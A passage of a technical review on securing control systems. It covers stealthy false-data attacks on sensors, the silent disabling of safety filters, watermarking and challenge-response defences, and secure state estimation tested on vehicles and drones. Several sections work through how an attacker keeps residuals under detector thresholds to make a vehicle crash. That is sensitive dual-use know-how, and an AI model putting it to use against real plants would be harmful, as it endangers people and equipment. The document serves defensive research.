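| Replay | None for the false readings | Sensors, in order to record them | The same sensors, and the plant itself |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the plant | None | Commands |
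| Slowly introduced false bias | Limited | None | Some sensors or commands |
| Covert | Exact model of plant, controller and detector | All sensors and commands | All sensors and commands |

Replay needs the least knowledge, but it is certain to work only if the attacker replays every sensor. If some sensors still give true readings, the attacker must know enough about the plant to keep the disturbance from affecting them. A covert attack with complete knowledge and access is provably undetectable, according to Anand and colleagues.

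### Staying below the threshold

An attack that is undetectable without noise is also undetectable with it. Noise gives attackers more opportunities because the detector has to ignore small residuals. The report calls an attack stealthy if it stays below a given detector's threshold, even if a more sensitive detector might catch it.

Suppose the attacker controls the vehicle's position reading and always reports 0.2 m more than the observer predicts. This keeps the residual exactly at the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm. The observer corrects its estimate by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m every second, which adds up to 6 m in a minute. By then the false reading is 6.2 m too long, but the detector compares it with an estimate that is 6 m too long. If the monitor starts full braking from 20 m/s when it computes a distance of 40 m, the true distance is 34 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle at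 about 7.7 m/s.

The CUSUM test described earlier slows the drift. If the residual's normal standard deviation is 0.05 m, the test limits the attacker to a sustained residual of about 0.06 m, which moves the estimate by 1.8 m a minute. At that rate, the attacker needs a little over three minutes to reach 6 m.

Such a tight limit may be impractical because ordinary faults can look the same as an attack. If the speedometer reads 0.1 m/s too high, an error of half a per cent at 20 m/s, the observer underestimates the distance and the residual settles at 0.2 m. A detector that tolerates this error must also tolerate the attack. Lowering the gain doesn't help here. With a gain of 0.25, the same speedometer error produces a residual of 0.4 m, so the threshold has to double and the attacker can again move the estimate by 0.1 m per second. In general, the attacker can make the estimate drift at a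 rate equal to the largest speed error that the detector tolerates.

### Switching off a safety filter

A safety filter is a natural target for this kind of drift because it uses the state estimate to decide which commands are safe. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) shows how an attacker can make the filter accept unsafe commands while every residual stays within the threshold. The attacker feeds in false sensor readings that push the estimate towards the interior of the safe set, so the filter computes a larger safety margin than the plant has.

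Suppose the vehicle is 36 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, but its distance estimate is 6 m too long. Using the earlier margin, h = d − v²/10, the filter computes 2 m. The true margin is −4 m, so the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Arnström and Teixeira tested the attack in a simulation of an object that moves along a line and must not pass a certain point. The controller constantly pushed the object towards that point with full force. Without an attack, the filter would have stopped it. During the attack, the estimated state remained in the safe set while the object passed the point within the three-second simulation. Equally large false readings in random directions did not switch off the filter, so the damage came from the consistent direction of the attack's false readings.

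The attacker in this study needed detailed knowledge of the system, including the observer gain, the alarm threshold and the current state estimate. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) later removed most of these requirements. This second attacker starts without knowing the plant's dynamics, the safe set or the gain, and learns substitutes by observing the commands, the readings and the observer's predictions. In simulation, the attack drove an inverted pendulum out of its safe set despite the filter. Keeping the model secret is therefore weak protection against an intruder who can watch the system for some time.

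As a defence, the first paper adds a detector that checks the direction of the residuals as well as their size. The detector computes a score between −1 and 1 for how strongly each correction to the estimate increases the apparent safety margin. Random residuals should average near 0, while the attack gives a constant 1. In the simulation, a detector that averaged the score over a quarter of a second and raised an alarm above 0.9 caught the attack after about 0.2 seconds.

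The attacker in this test did not try to avoid the new detector. The score is proportional to the size of the residual, so an attacker could reduce every false residual by 11% and hold the score at 0.89. The estimate would still drift at 89% of the original speed. A lower alarm level would restrict the attacker more, but it could also cause false alarms when an ordinary fault, such as the speedometer error, keeps pushing the estimate in the unsafe direction.

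### How far a stealthy attack can move the estimate

Safety filters can allow for errors in the estimate if engineers know how large those errors can get. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, study when the maximum error for normal operation also holds under a stealthy attack. In their model, the disturbances are bounded, and the attacker controls every sensor and can choose any residual up to the threshold.

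Let w be the estimation error, x − x̂. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

dw/dt = Aw − Kr + disturbances

In a healthy system, r is Cw plus noise, so the term −Kr corrects the error w. During the attack, the attacker chooses r, so the same term can increase the error. Only the plant's own dynamics, Aw, can then reduce it.

If the plant is unstable, Aw makes errors grow, and a stealthy attacker can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. The error can stay within its normal bound only if A is stable, meaning that deviations die out without correction. The vehicle's position fails this condition because a position error neither grows nor shrinks by itself, which is why the 6 m drift could continue indefinitely. If errors faded at 10% per second, the drift with the same gain and threshold would level off at 1 m. For unstable plants, Stafström and colleagues recommend a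 local controller that stabilises the plant. Its sensors must be inaccessible to the attacker, so they become part of the trusted base.

Stability alone is not enough. Let D be the largest disturbance. The error under attack is certain to stay within the normal bound if

G₁D + G₂ν ≤ G₀D

where G₀ is the greatest factor by which the observer's error can amplify disturbances in normal operation, G₁ is the corresponding factor during an attack, and G₂ is the factor for the attacker's residual. Engineers can check this condition before deployment without knowing what strategy the attacker will use.

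Stafström and colleagues give an example with two state variables and a threshold high enough to rule out false alarms. The error is at most 1.22 in normal operation, but the bound on it under attack is 19.37. Even a threshold close to zero would leave a bound of about 5, so no threshold can meet the condition for this plant and observer. When a safety filter allowed for errors of up to 1.22, the simulated attack drove the plant to an unsafe state. The plant stayed safe with an allowance of 19.37, but a margin that large can seriously restrict what the controller can do.

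The observer can also be redesigned to rely less on the readings. Setting its gain to zero would remove the attacker's influence entirely, but the observer would then not use its sensor readings at all. Stafström and colleagues instead choose a gain that minimises a weighted combination of the errors with and without an attack. In 100 randomly generated stable systems, this brought the bound under attack closer to the normal one than a Kalman filter did, but usually made the error in normal operation larger.

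Lowering the threshold also limits the attacker, but it causes false alarms. With a threshold that rules out false alarms, the calculated bound under attack is never smaller than the normal bound, and the two are rarely equal. Engineers who want the bound under attack to be no larger than the normal bound therefore generally have to accept some false alarms. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, lowering the threshold to 75% of the level that rules out false alarms often caused few of them, because random disturbances seldom reach their theoretical worst case. In the two-variable example, this reduction would lower the bound under attack by only 19%, from 19.37 to about 15.8.

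Larger reductions can cause too many false alarms. Suppose the vehicle's detector checks ten readings a second, and the residual's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A threshold of 0.2 m produces about two false alarms an hour. Halving the threshold to 0.1 m halves the drift to 3 m a minute, but produces more than 1,600 false alarms an hour, which would make the vehicle unusable if it braked at every alarm.

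## Testing sensors with a secret signal

An attacker who knows the plant's model and the commands can compute false readings that match a monitor's predictions exactly. Physical watermarking makes the commands partly unpredictable by having an actuator add a small, secret random signal to each one. A monitor then checks that the readings respond to the signal. Readings that an attacker recorded or computed without knowing the signal don't show this response.

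### Replayed readings

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed testing sensors with a secret signal in 2009, as a defence against replay attacks. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), this was apparently the first use of watermarking in control. Mo and Sinopoli also worked out which systems need it. When a replay begins, the monitor's state estimate differs from its estimate at the time of the recording. In some control loops, this difference grows until an ordinary detector raises an alarm. In others it dies out, and the recording then looks like normal operation.

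Suppose natural noise gives the residual a variance of 4, and the response to the watermark has a variance of 1. The monitor knows the watermark and subtracts the expected response, so an uncompromised sensor's residual still has a variance of 4. A replayed recording contains the response to an old watermark but not to the current one, so its residual has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A chi-squared test with a threshold of 9 raises an alarm on 1.4% of replayed readings, compared with 0.3% of genuine ones. Averaging over many readings makes the difference clearer.

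### Two tests for a one-state plant

Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the idea from replay to any false readings. Their simplest plant has one state variable:

x[t+1] = a x[t] + b u[t] + w[t+1]

u[t] = g(z[t]) + e[t]

Here x is the true state, z is the reported reading, g is the control rule and w is natural noise with variance σ_w². The watermark e has variance σ_e², and the actuator draws a new value of e at every step. The attacker may know everything except the values of w and e.

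Without e, an attacker who controls the sensor knows every command, because it depends only on g and the readings the attacker has sent. The attacker can then report readings from a simulated plant with its own random noise, which no test can distinguish from honest ones. With the watermark, the actuator can check two averages:

1. The average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g(z[t]) − b e[t])² should be σ_w².
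2. The average of (z[t+1] − a z[t] − b g(z[t]))² should be σ_w² + b²σ_e².

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections is holding a constant speed, and x is its deviation from that speed in cm/s. Let b be 1, and let the standard deviation be 2 for the noise and 1 for the watermark. The tests should then give 4 and 5.

| Reported readings | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 5 |
| Replayed recording | 6 | 5 |
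| Simulated vehicle | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated vehicle, noise variance reduced to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| True readings with the estimated noise replaced | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The recording passes the second test and the simulation with reduced noise passes the first, so the actuator needs both tests. The gap between the two results also helps distinguish an attack from ordinary noise. On a gusty day with a noise variance of 5, an honest sensor gives 5 and 6 and fails both tests, but the gap is still 1. In all the attacks the gap is negative, because the readings do not follow the watermark as they should.

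In the last row, the attacker can see the vehicle's true speed. If the speed rises by 3 cm/s more than the control rule explains, the attacker cannot tell how much of the extra is due to wind and how much to the watermark. On average, four fifths is due to wind, so the attacker's best estimate of the wind's contribution is 2.4 cm/s. The attacker subtracts this estimate and adds fresh noise, but the subtraction also removes part of the watermark.

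The proof generalises this. Let v be whatever the attacker adds to the noise in the readings. Passing test 1 requires the average of v² + 2vw to be zero, and passing test 2 requires the average of v × e to be zero. Since the attacker sees only the sum be + w, any correlation between v and w comes with a proportional correlation between v and e. Test 2 requires v to be uncorrelated with e, so v must also be uncorrelated with w, and test 1 then requires the average of v² to be zero.

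### What the theorem guarantees

If the readings pass both tests, v² averages zero over an infinite run, however the readings are falsified. Satchidanandan and Kumar extend this theorem to plants with many sensors, all of which may be hostile. If the plant is also stable, which here means that a is between −1 and 1, the average squared difference between the reported and true states is zero too.

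Stability matters because the error d in the reported state follows

d[t+1] = a d[t] + v[t+1]

If a is 1, as it is for a vehicle's position, a single false jump of 30 m never fades, even though v is zero at every other step. A test on individual readings would catch that jump. If a is 1.1, an initial error of 1 mm, which is far too small to notice, grows to more than 10 m in 97 steps with no further interference.

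An average over infinite time also ignores any attack that ends. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, point out that detection of such attacks is not guaranteed. Satchidanandan and Kumar recommend averaging over a moving window, so that months of untampered readings cannot dilute the effect of a sudden attack. They tested a windowed version in a simulation of a second-order plant, with a watermark as strong as the noise. The attacker estimated the noise and replaced it, as in the last row of the table. The test statistic rose steadily from about the start of the attack, at step 4,500. They did not specify an alarm threshold, so the simulation gives no false-alarm rate or exact detection delay.

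The tests above assume that the plant's dynamics are constant, but a car, for example, responds differently to steering at different speeds. Porter and colleagues rescale each residual by the spread expected at that moment, and prove that the resulting test detects a broad class of persistent replay attacks on plants whose dynamics change over time.

### The cost of a faster alarm

The watermark disturbs the plant like extra noise. For a stable plant under a suitable linear control rule, the variance of the state is proportional to σ_w² + b²σ_e². A watermark half as strong as the noise adds 25% to the variance, or 12% to the standard deviation.

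A weaker watermark costs less but takes longer to reveal an attack. Suppose the attacker reports a simulated vehicle and the monitor measures how strongly the readings correlate with the watermark. To limit false alarms to one window in 1,000 and missed attacks to 5%, the monitor needs about 22σ_w²/(b²σ_e²) readings. With ten readings a second and a speed of 20 m/s, this gives:

| Strength of the watermark relative to the noise | Increase in typical deviation | Readings needed | Distance travelled |
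|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 41% | 22 | 45 m |
| Half | 12% | 90 | 180 m |
| A quarter | 3% | 360 | 720 m |

Even the strongest of these is too slow for a vehicle that is 50 m from an obstacle and needs 40 m to stop. An attacker who distorts the readings less would take longer to detect. The delays matter much less for a large water tank or a heated building.

For noise that is not normally distributed, Satchidanandan and Kumar prove their result only when the watermark's effect has the same distribution as the noise. This requirement fixes the performance loss at 41%, the highest level in the table.

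*An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) treats choosing the watermark as an optimisation problem. The engineer limits how much the watermark can add to the control cost, which combines deviations in the readings with control effort. The method then finds the watermark that makes replay easiest to detect within that limit. The best one usually moves all the actuators together in a fixed proportion, instead of giving each its own random signal.

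Their algorithm also learns the plant's parameters while the system runs, using the watermark as a test input. It assumes that nobody attacks during the learning phase. They simulated a plant with five state variables and three sensors, and allowed the watermark to add 10% to the control cost. After 10,000 steps of learning, the attacker recorded 100 readings and replayed them. In the run they show, the detector's score rose well above its normal level.

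### Why the active-monitor theorem still holds

Watermarking works because the signal is secret and the actuator is honest. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that active monitors detect no more attacks than dynamic ones, but their theorem assumes neither condition. It concerns whether false signals exist that would hide an attack. It allows the attacker to know the plant's state and disturb the plant itself, and it sets no limit on what the attacker can compute. For the simulated vehicle, suitable false readings exist for every watermark, but the attacker can't compute them without knowing the watermark.

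The two results agree that watermarking misses some attacks that don't depend on the secret. Covert attacks, described in the previous section, leave the watermark's response intact, and Porter and colleagues note that watermarking cannot detect zero-dynamics attacks either. The error that grew from 1 mm to 10 m is an example of a zero-dynamics attack, because it follows the plant's own dynamics and v stays at zero.

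### Changing the plant's dynamics

The defender can also keep the plant's dynamics secret. *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2016) switches the plant between several configurations in a sequence the attacker cannot predict. The attacker may know all the configurations but not which one is active.

Suppose a one-state plant multiplies deviations by 0.8 at each step in one configuration and by 0.9 in another. An attacker who guesses 0.9 adds 10 to the first reading and 9 to the second. If the factor is actually 0.8, the second addition needed to be 8 to look natural, so two noise-free readings are enough to expose the false sensor. The configurations must not share any such factor, and each must last long enough for the difference to show.

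Identifying false sensors ordinarily requires many redundant sensors. To identify any q false sensors in a fixed plant, the monitor must be able to compute the state after removing any 2q sensors. Weerakkody and Sinopoli aim to reduce the 2q to q by using secret dynamics. They prove that, without noise, the monitor will identify every sensor that the attacker keeps falsifying. With noise, the guarantee covers only attacks that would make the estimation error grow without limit.

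The simulated plant had 15 state variables, ten sensors and seven configurations, and it switched configuration at random every 30 steps. The attacker falsified five sensors and guessed the configuration. The monitor detected the attack in 2 steps and identified all five falsified sensors in 10. Identifying them would be impossible in a fixed plant, because the monitor would have to compute the state with all ten sensors removed. However, when the attacker knew the sequence of configurations, the estimation error grew out of control while the residuals looked normal.

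The defence assumes that the attacker sees neither the commands nor the true readings. An attacker who can see the readings could, for instance, multiply them all by 1.2. In a noise-free linear plant without control inputs, the altered readings would look like the result of a larger starting state in every configuration. The plant must also have dynamics that engineers can change safely, and Weerakkody and Sinopoli do not cover the changes the controller would need.

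### Sensors that emit their own signal

Radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back. PyCRA, a physical challenge-response scheme that Shoukry and colleagues presented in 2015, tests these sensors by stopping their transmissions at random moments. A true echo stops too, so any signal that still arrives must come from another source, possibly an attacker's transmitter.

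An attacker can try to detect each pause and stop transmitting too, but reacting takes time. If the attacker's equipment needs 5 microseconds to react and the receiver takes a sample every microsecond, about five samples will contain a signal that should not be there. Equipment that reacts between two samples could escape detection, so the defence depends on the receiver sampling faster than the attacker can react.

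The test does not affect the plant's motion, and the sensor misses only a few measurements during the pauses. The test protects against false signals from outside the sensor but not against hostile electronics inside it, which would be able to detect when the transmitter was off. It also does not work for sensors that transmit nothing, such as thermometers and satellite-positioning receivers.

### Probing a suspect sensor

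A watermark disturbs the plant all the time. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a monitor that probes only when it is unclear whether a sensor is compromised. Each part of the state estimate depends on a known set of sensors, so the monitor can use the alarms on each part to compute the probability that each sensor is compromised.

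When that probability falls in an uncertain range, the monitor makes two state estimates, one with the suspect sensor and one without it. From the commands that are safe under both estimates, it chooses the one for which their predictions of the next readings differ most. It then updates the probability based on which prediction was closer to the actual readings. The monitor ignores sensors that it considers compromised.

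This works only if the effect of a command depends on the state. In a linear plant, a command shifts both predictions equally, so it reveals nothing. The test used a cart that had to balance a pole, which meets this condition because a push on the cart turns an upright pole more than a leaning one.

The cart had a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor, and the attacker added constant errors to their readings. Andersson and Dán ran 50 simulations of each attack. The five comparison methods dropped the pole in every run of every scenario except a half-second attack on the encoder, although one of them received a signal when the attack ended. The new method failed significantly less often, with or without probing, so much of the improvement came from identifying and ignoring the attacked sensors. Probing helped most when several sensors were attacked. In one scenario, the attack on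 the encoder ended a second before the attack on the inertial sensor, and the version with probing started using the encoder again sooner.

The attacks did not adapt to the probes. Unlike a watermark, these probes are not random, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and sees the same readings could predict the probes and falsify the response. Andersson and Dán also assume that the attacker cannot change the commands.

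### A compromised actuator

If the sensors are honest, a disobedient actuator is often easy to detect because the plant does not move as commanded. An attacker who controls both the actuator and the sensors knows the watermark, and can add the expected response to a simulation:

z[t+1] = a z[t] + b g(z[t]) + b e[t] + w′[t+1]

where w′ is the attacker's own noise. In the vehicle example the two tests then give 4 and 5, the same as for an honest sensor. The readings no longer contain any information about the real vehicle.

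Even without full control of the actuator, an attacker who sees the complete command u and knows the control rule can subtract g(z) to obtain the watermark. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore generate the signal in the actuator and assume that the network is secure. The trusted base also includes the random number generator, the plant model and the computer that runs the tests.

Stuxnet's pressure attack shows why the location matters. Its 21-second recording could not have contained the response to a fresh watermark, so a check in the legitimate control program might have exposed the attack. But the malware sat between that program and the valves, so a more elaborate version could have read each command, calculated the response and added it to the recording.

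## Safe control when some sensors are compromised

If an attacker controls only some of a plant's sensors, the others still give true readings, and a monitor can use those readings without a secret signal. For example, if at most one of three range sensors is false, readings of 50, 50 and 65 m mean that the obstacle is 50 m away. With only two sensors, readings of 50 and 65 m leave both distances possible, but the vehicle can still stay safe by acting on the shorter one, as in the first section.

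Secure state reconstruction means computing a plant's state when at most s of its p sensors are compromised, without knowing which ones. Control theorists usually assume that the attacker knows the plant, its true state and the defence, and can make the compromised sensors report anything. The only limits are that the attacker can compromise at most s sensors and cannot change which ones while the monitor collects its data.

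### When the readings determine the state

A system is observable if a monitor can compute its state from readings over several steps, given the model and the commands. One range sensor makes the vehicle observable, because successive distances also reveal the speed. A speedometer alone is not enough, because it does not measure the distance to the obstacle. A system is s-sparse observable if it stays observable after any s sensors are removed. A vehicle with three range sensors is 2-sparse observable. A vehicle with two range sensors and a speedometer is only 1-sparse observable, because removing both range sensors leaves just the speedometer.

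Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give a short proof that noise-free readings determine a unique state if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that it stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Suppose that two different states could both explain the readings, each with at most s false sensors. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2s sensors as false, and the readings from the remaining sensors must fit both states. But if the system is 2s-sparse observable, those remaining readings fit only one state, which is a contradiction.

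Conversely, if removing some 2s sensors makes the system unobservable, then two different states can produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. The attacker can split the 2s sensors into two groups of s and arrange for one group's readings to match the first state and the other group's to match the second. The full set of readings then fits both states equally well, with s false sensors in either case.

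This is why no method can guarantee a unique answer when half or more of the sensors may be false. If s is half of p, removing 2s sensors leaves none. For example, if four range sensors read 50, 50, 65 and 65 m and up to two may be false, either distance could be correct. A majority of correct sensors is necessary but not sufficient. If a system has two range sensors and a speedometer, and one range sensor has a constant error, two of the three sensors are correct, but the speedometer readings can't show which range sensor is wrong.

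*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates the condition to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can correct one error by majority vote. With two errors, the receiver can still detect a problem because the copies disagree, but the vote gives the wrong bit. In general, a code can detect s errors if any two valid messages differ in more than s places, and can correct s errors if they differ in more than 2s places. Similarly, detecting an attack on s sensors requires s-sparse observability, and recovering the state requires 2s-sparse observability.

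Liu (2025) claims in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* that the state can be reconstructed even when more than half the sensors are false. However, the paper's first theorem proves only that the true state is on a list of candidates, one for each possible set of false sensors. Liu acknowledges that this does not reveal which candidate is true, and proposes searching a similar list for a value that occurs repeatedly. Liu considers it very hard for attackers to prevent this search from working. But in the example with four range sensors, 50 m and 65 m would each occur twice, so repetition would not identify the true one, and the impossibility proof applies to any method.

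*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the 2s condition to plants where up to r actuators may also be false. The monitor must then be able to compute the state with any 2s sensors removed and without knowing what any 2r actuators are doing. Some plants meet this condition even if every actuator is false. For example, if a vehicle has three range sensors and three speedometers, and one of the six is false, the majority readings give its distance and speed whatever the engine and brakes do. The monitor can then compute the state but may be unable to control the vehicle.

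### A command that is safe in every plausible state

Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, study what a monitor can do when the 2s condition fails. They compute all the plausible states, meaning every state that could explain the readings with at most s false sensors. They then apply the barrier-function filter described earlier to all of them at once. Each cycle has five steps:

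1. Collect the readings and commands from the last few time steps, at least as many steps as the plant has state variables.
2. For each possible set of p − s sensors, look for a state at the start of this period that explains all their readings.
3. If there is none, discard the set, because it must contain a false sensor. Otherwise keep the state.
4. Use the model and the past commands to calculate where each of these states would have led by now.
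5. Choose the command closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies h(next state) ≥ (1−γ)h(present state) for every plausible state.

At least one of the sets contains only uncompromised sensors, so the true state is always among the plausible ones. A command that is safe for every plausible state is therefore safe for the real plant.

Suppose the vehicle's two range sensors read 50 and 65 m, its speed is 20 m/s, and the monitor runs every half second. The margin h = d − v²/10 is 10 m in one plausible state and 25 m in the other. With γ = 0.5, the margin half a second later must be at least 5 m in the first state and 12.5 m in the second. The first condition requires braking at about 2.4 m/s² or more, while the second allows acceleration of up to about 1.2 m/s². The filter therefore brakes at about 2.4 m/s², unless the controller has already commanded harder braking.

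If the system is s-sparse observable, each set of p − s sensors yields at most one state, so the number of plausible states is finite. Otherwise, some attacks leave infinitely many plausible states. The filter can still work in that case if the safety requirement does not depend on the unknown quantity. For example, a vehicle can obey a speed limit without any information about its position.

Tan and colleagues also derive a condition that engineers can check before deployment. Their example is a vehicle that moves in two dimensions, with two sensors for its position and two for its velocity along each axis. One false sensor can make the position ambiguous, because the two position sensors disagree, but the velocity stays unambiguous because it can also be calculated from the position readings. Engineers can therefore guarantee in advance that the vehicle will stay within a velocity limit,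 but not within a position limit. The guarantee assumes that the vehicle can accelerate as hard as necessary.

In a simulation of the same vehicle, the attacker controlled three of the eight sensors: a position sensor and a velocity sensor on the first axis, and a position sensor on the second. These sensors reported the readings of an imaginary vehicle with a different starting point and speed. Three pairs of sensors disagreed, and since there were only three false sensors, each pair contained exactly one. On the first axis, position and velocity had to be consistent with each other, which left two possibilities. The second axis had two possible positions, so there were four plausible states. The filter kept both the real and the imaginary vehicle within their limits while staying close to the controller's commands.

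### Noise and nonlinear plants

With noisy sensors, even honest readings disagree slightly. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that the noise in each reading never exceeds a known limit, d_max. For each set of p − s sensors, their monitor finds the state that makes the largest mismatch with the readings as small as possible. If this smallest mismatch, d*, is greater than d_max, noise cannot explain it and the monitor discards the set. Otherwise, all the plausible states for that set lie within a distance of

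(d_max + d*)/m

of the state it found, where m measures how strongly the readings depend on the state. Each plausible point thus becomes a region. The region can grow as the monitor calculates forward to the present. For instance, if errors can grow by 5% at each step, the radius can grow by 63% over ten steps. The filter adds a safety margin for each region, so that a command that passes at the centre is safe throughout.

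Suppose the vehicle's three range sensors read 50, 52 and 56 m, with noise of up to 2 m and at most one false sensor. At least two readings must then be within 2 m of the true distance. This holds for the first two readings if the distance is between 50 and 52 m, and for the last two only if it is exactly 54 m. No distance is within 2 m of both the first and last readings. Three sensors no longer determine a single distance, but the monitor can still brake for an obstacle at 50 m, the shortest of the possible distances.

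Mishra and colleagues consider normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. Their monitor runs a Kalman filter for each set of sensors it tries and checks over a long period whether the readings deviate from the filter's predictions by more than noise would explain. They prove that, in the worst case, the resulting estimate is about as accurate as it would be if the false sensors were known from the start.

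The methods above all assume linear dynamics. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the filter to nonlinear plants whose commands stay constant between samples. For each set of sensors, any suitable estimator computes a past state. The monitor simulates the plant forward from that state and discards it if the simulated readings don't match the real ones. In practice, each estimate is accurate only to within some distance δ because of numerical errors and disturbances. If the 2s condition holds, every surviving estimate lies within 4δ of the true state, because the region of radius δ around it must overlap with one computed from uncompromised sensors alone, and two overlapping regions are together at most 4δ across.

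In a simulation, a wheeled robot had five sensors, which measured its two position coordinates, its distance and direction from a fixed point, and its heading. The attacker falsified both position coordinates so that the robot appeared to be heading in a slightly different direction. A remote controller that received only these two readings kept the falsified position on the planned curve while the robot's actual position left the permitted band. An onboard filter that used all five sensors kept the robot inside the band and intervened only near the edge.

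Any three of the five sensors are enough to compute this robot's state, except when it stands still or always moves parallel to one of the axes. If the monitor has left out the heading sensor, it cannot determine a stationary robot's heading. Stopping may therefore keep the robot safe but make it harder to choose a safe command for moving again.

### Drone tests

In their drone study, Tan and colleagues tested the filter in a detailed simulation and on a Holybro X500 quadrotor. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, handled the nonlinear task of stabilising the drone, so the filter needed only a simple linear model in which velocity follows the command after a short lag. The filter received eight readings, two each for position and velocity along each of two horizontal axes. This arrangement is 1-sparse observable, so the guarantee covers one false reading.

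The drone flew repeatedly around four points near the corners of a square that it was not allowed to leave. It first flew with an ordinary safety filter. The researchers then falsified one position reading in one of four ways, and finally switched on the secure filter. These are the results with the ordinary filter during the attack:

| False position reading | Simulation (12 m square) | Real drone (6 m square) |
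|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one value | Left the square | Left the square |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Scaled down to 20% or 25% | Left the square | Left the square |
| Shifted by 0.5 m or 1.5 m | Stayed inside | Left the square |

The shift was 0.5 m in the simulation and 1.5 m on the real drone, which probably explains the different outcomes. After the researchers switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square wherever it had left it and continued its route.

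In the shift test on the real drone, the secure filter kept the drone further from one side of the square than necessary, as the theory predicts. A constant shift of 1.5 m contradicts no other reading, so the true and shifted positions both remain plausible. By contrast, the monitor can exclude a reading that stays fixed while the drone moves, because it contradicts the velocity readings. When the drone is 1.5 m from the centre, the shifted reading places it on the boundary, 3 m from the centre, so the filter has to stop it at 1.5 m.

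When no command satisfied the condition for every plausible state, the drone received a zero-velocity command, which the researchers describe as safe but conservative. They do not report how often this happened. Hovering is a reasonable fallback for a quadrotor inside a fixed boundary.

The safety theorem for noisy readings assumes that a suitable command always exists. Tan and colleagues note that this is hard to verify, and that under some attacks no command can rule out danger. For nonlinear plants, they prove that a suitable command always exists only for the noise-free case with 2s-sparse observability, where there is one plausible state and the barrier function guarantees a command for it. With several plausible states, or with disturbances, they also assume that a suitable command exists.

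### The number of sensor sets

The drone's monitor had only eight sets of seven readings to check. The number of sets grows rapidly with more sensors and more false ones. Three false sensors out of eight give 56 sets, five out of 20 give 15,504, and ten out of 40 give about 848 million. At 20 decisions a second, a monitor with 15,504 sets has about 3 microseconds to check each one. In their 2024 paper, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that because of this growth, their method may not scale to large systems.

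A better algorithm would not remove the problem entirely, because finding a state that explains the readings with the fewest false sensors is NP-hard, as Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*. No algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof shows that an algorithm for this problem could also find the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to a set of linear equations, which is known to be NP-hard. Checking whether a system is 2s-sparse observable is coNP-complete, so it is also hard in general.

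For many plants, reconstructing the state is easier than in the worst case. The motion of a linear plant is a combination of basic patterns called modes, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate. If at most s sensors are compromised and at least 2s + 1 sensors can each reconstruct a given mode alone, then at least s + 1 of those are uncompromised and agree, so a majority vote gives the right answer. Mao and colleagues show that this takes only polynomial time. They also prove that if the plant has only one independent mode for each rate, voting works whenever the state can be uniquely reconstructed.

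For other plants, Showkatbakhsh and colleagues use a logic solver to avoid checking every set of sensors. When a set is inconsistent, the solver looks for a small group within it that conflicts. For example, if two range sensors contradict each other, it can rule out every set that contains both. In their simulations, this scales well, although the worst case is still exponential. The solver stops once it finds the true state, which is enough under the 2s condition, but a filter that must allow for several plausible states needs all of them.

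### Choosing the number of false sensors

Engineers have to estimate s, the number of sensors an attacker could control, because the mathematics does not determine it. If their estimate is too low, the monitor may accept a false state as correct. Suppose a vehicle is 50 m from an obstacle, but two of its three range sensors read 65 m. A monitor that allows for only one false sensor will reject the correct reading. If the 15 m error persists and the monitor starts full braking at a computed distance of 40 m, the vehicle is actually 25 m from the obstacle and will hit it at about 12 m/s.

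Allowing for too many false sensors makes the system easy to disrupt. If the three sensors read 50, 50 and 5 m, a monitor that allows for one false sensor ignores the 5 m reading, but a monitor that allows for two has to treat it as plausible and stop the system.

In the eight-sensor vehicle, the attack made the state easier to determine. The monitor allowed for three false sensors, and it could narrow the state to four possibilities only because three pairs of sensors disagreed. If the attacker had done nothing, all the readings would have agreed, but the monitor could not have ruled out that both position sensors on one axis were false. Any position on that axis would then have been plausible, and no command would have satisfied the position limit for all of them. If the monitor had allowed for only one false sensor, those matching readings would have determined the state exactly.

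The set of false sensors must also stay the same while the monitor collects its data. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over another sensor takes the attacker much longer than the plant takes to respond. The assumption fails if an intruder already has access to many sensors and falsifies a different few at each step. The number of sensors with false readings could then exceed s over several steps.

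### Sensors that share hardware or software

Counting sensors individually makes sense only if the attacker has to compromise each one separately. The nonlinear study explicitly assumes that sensors are independent. In the drone study, Tan and colleagues point out that false readings can also enter through compromised drivers or communication buses, either of which may carry data from several sensors.

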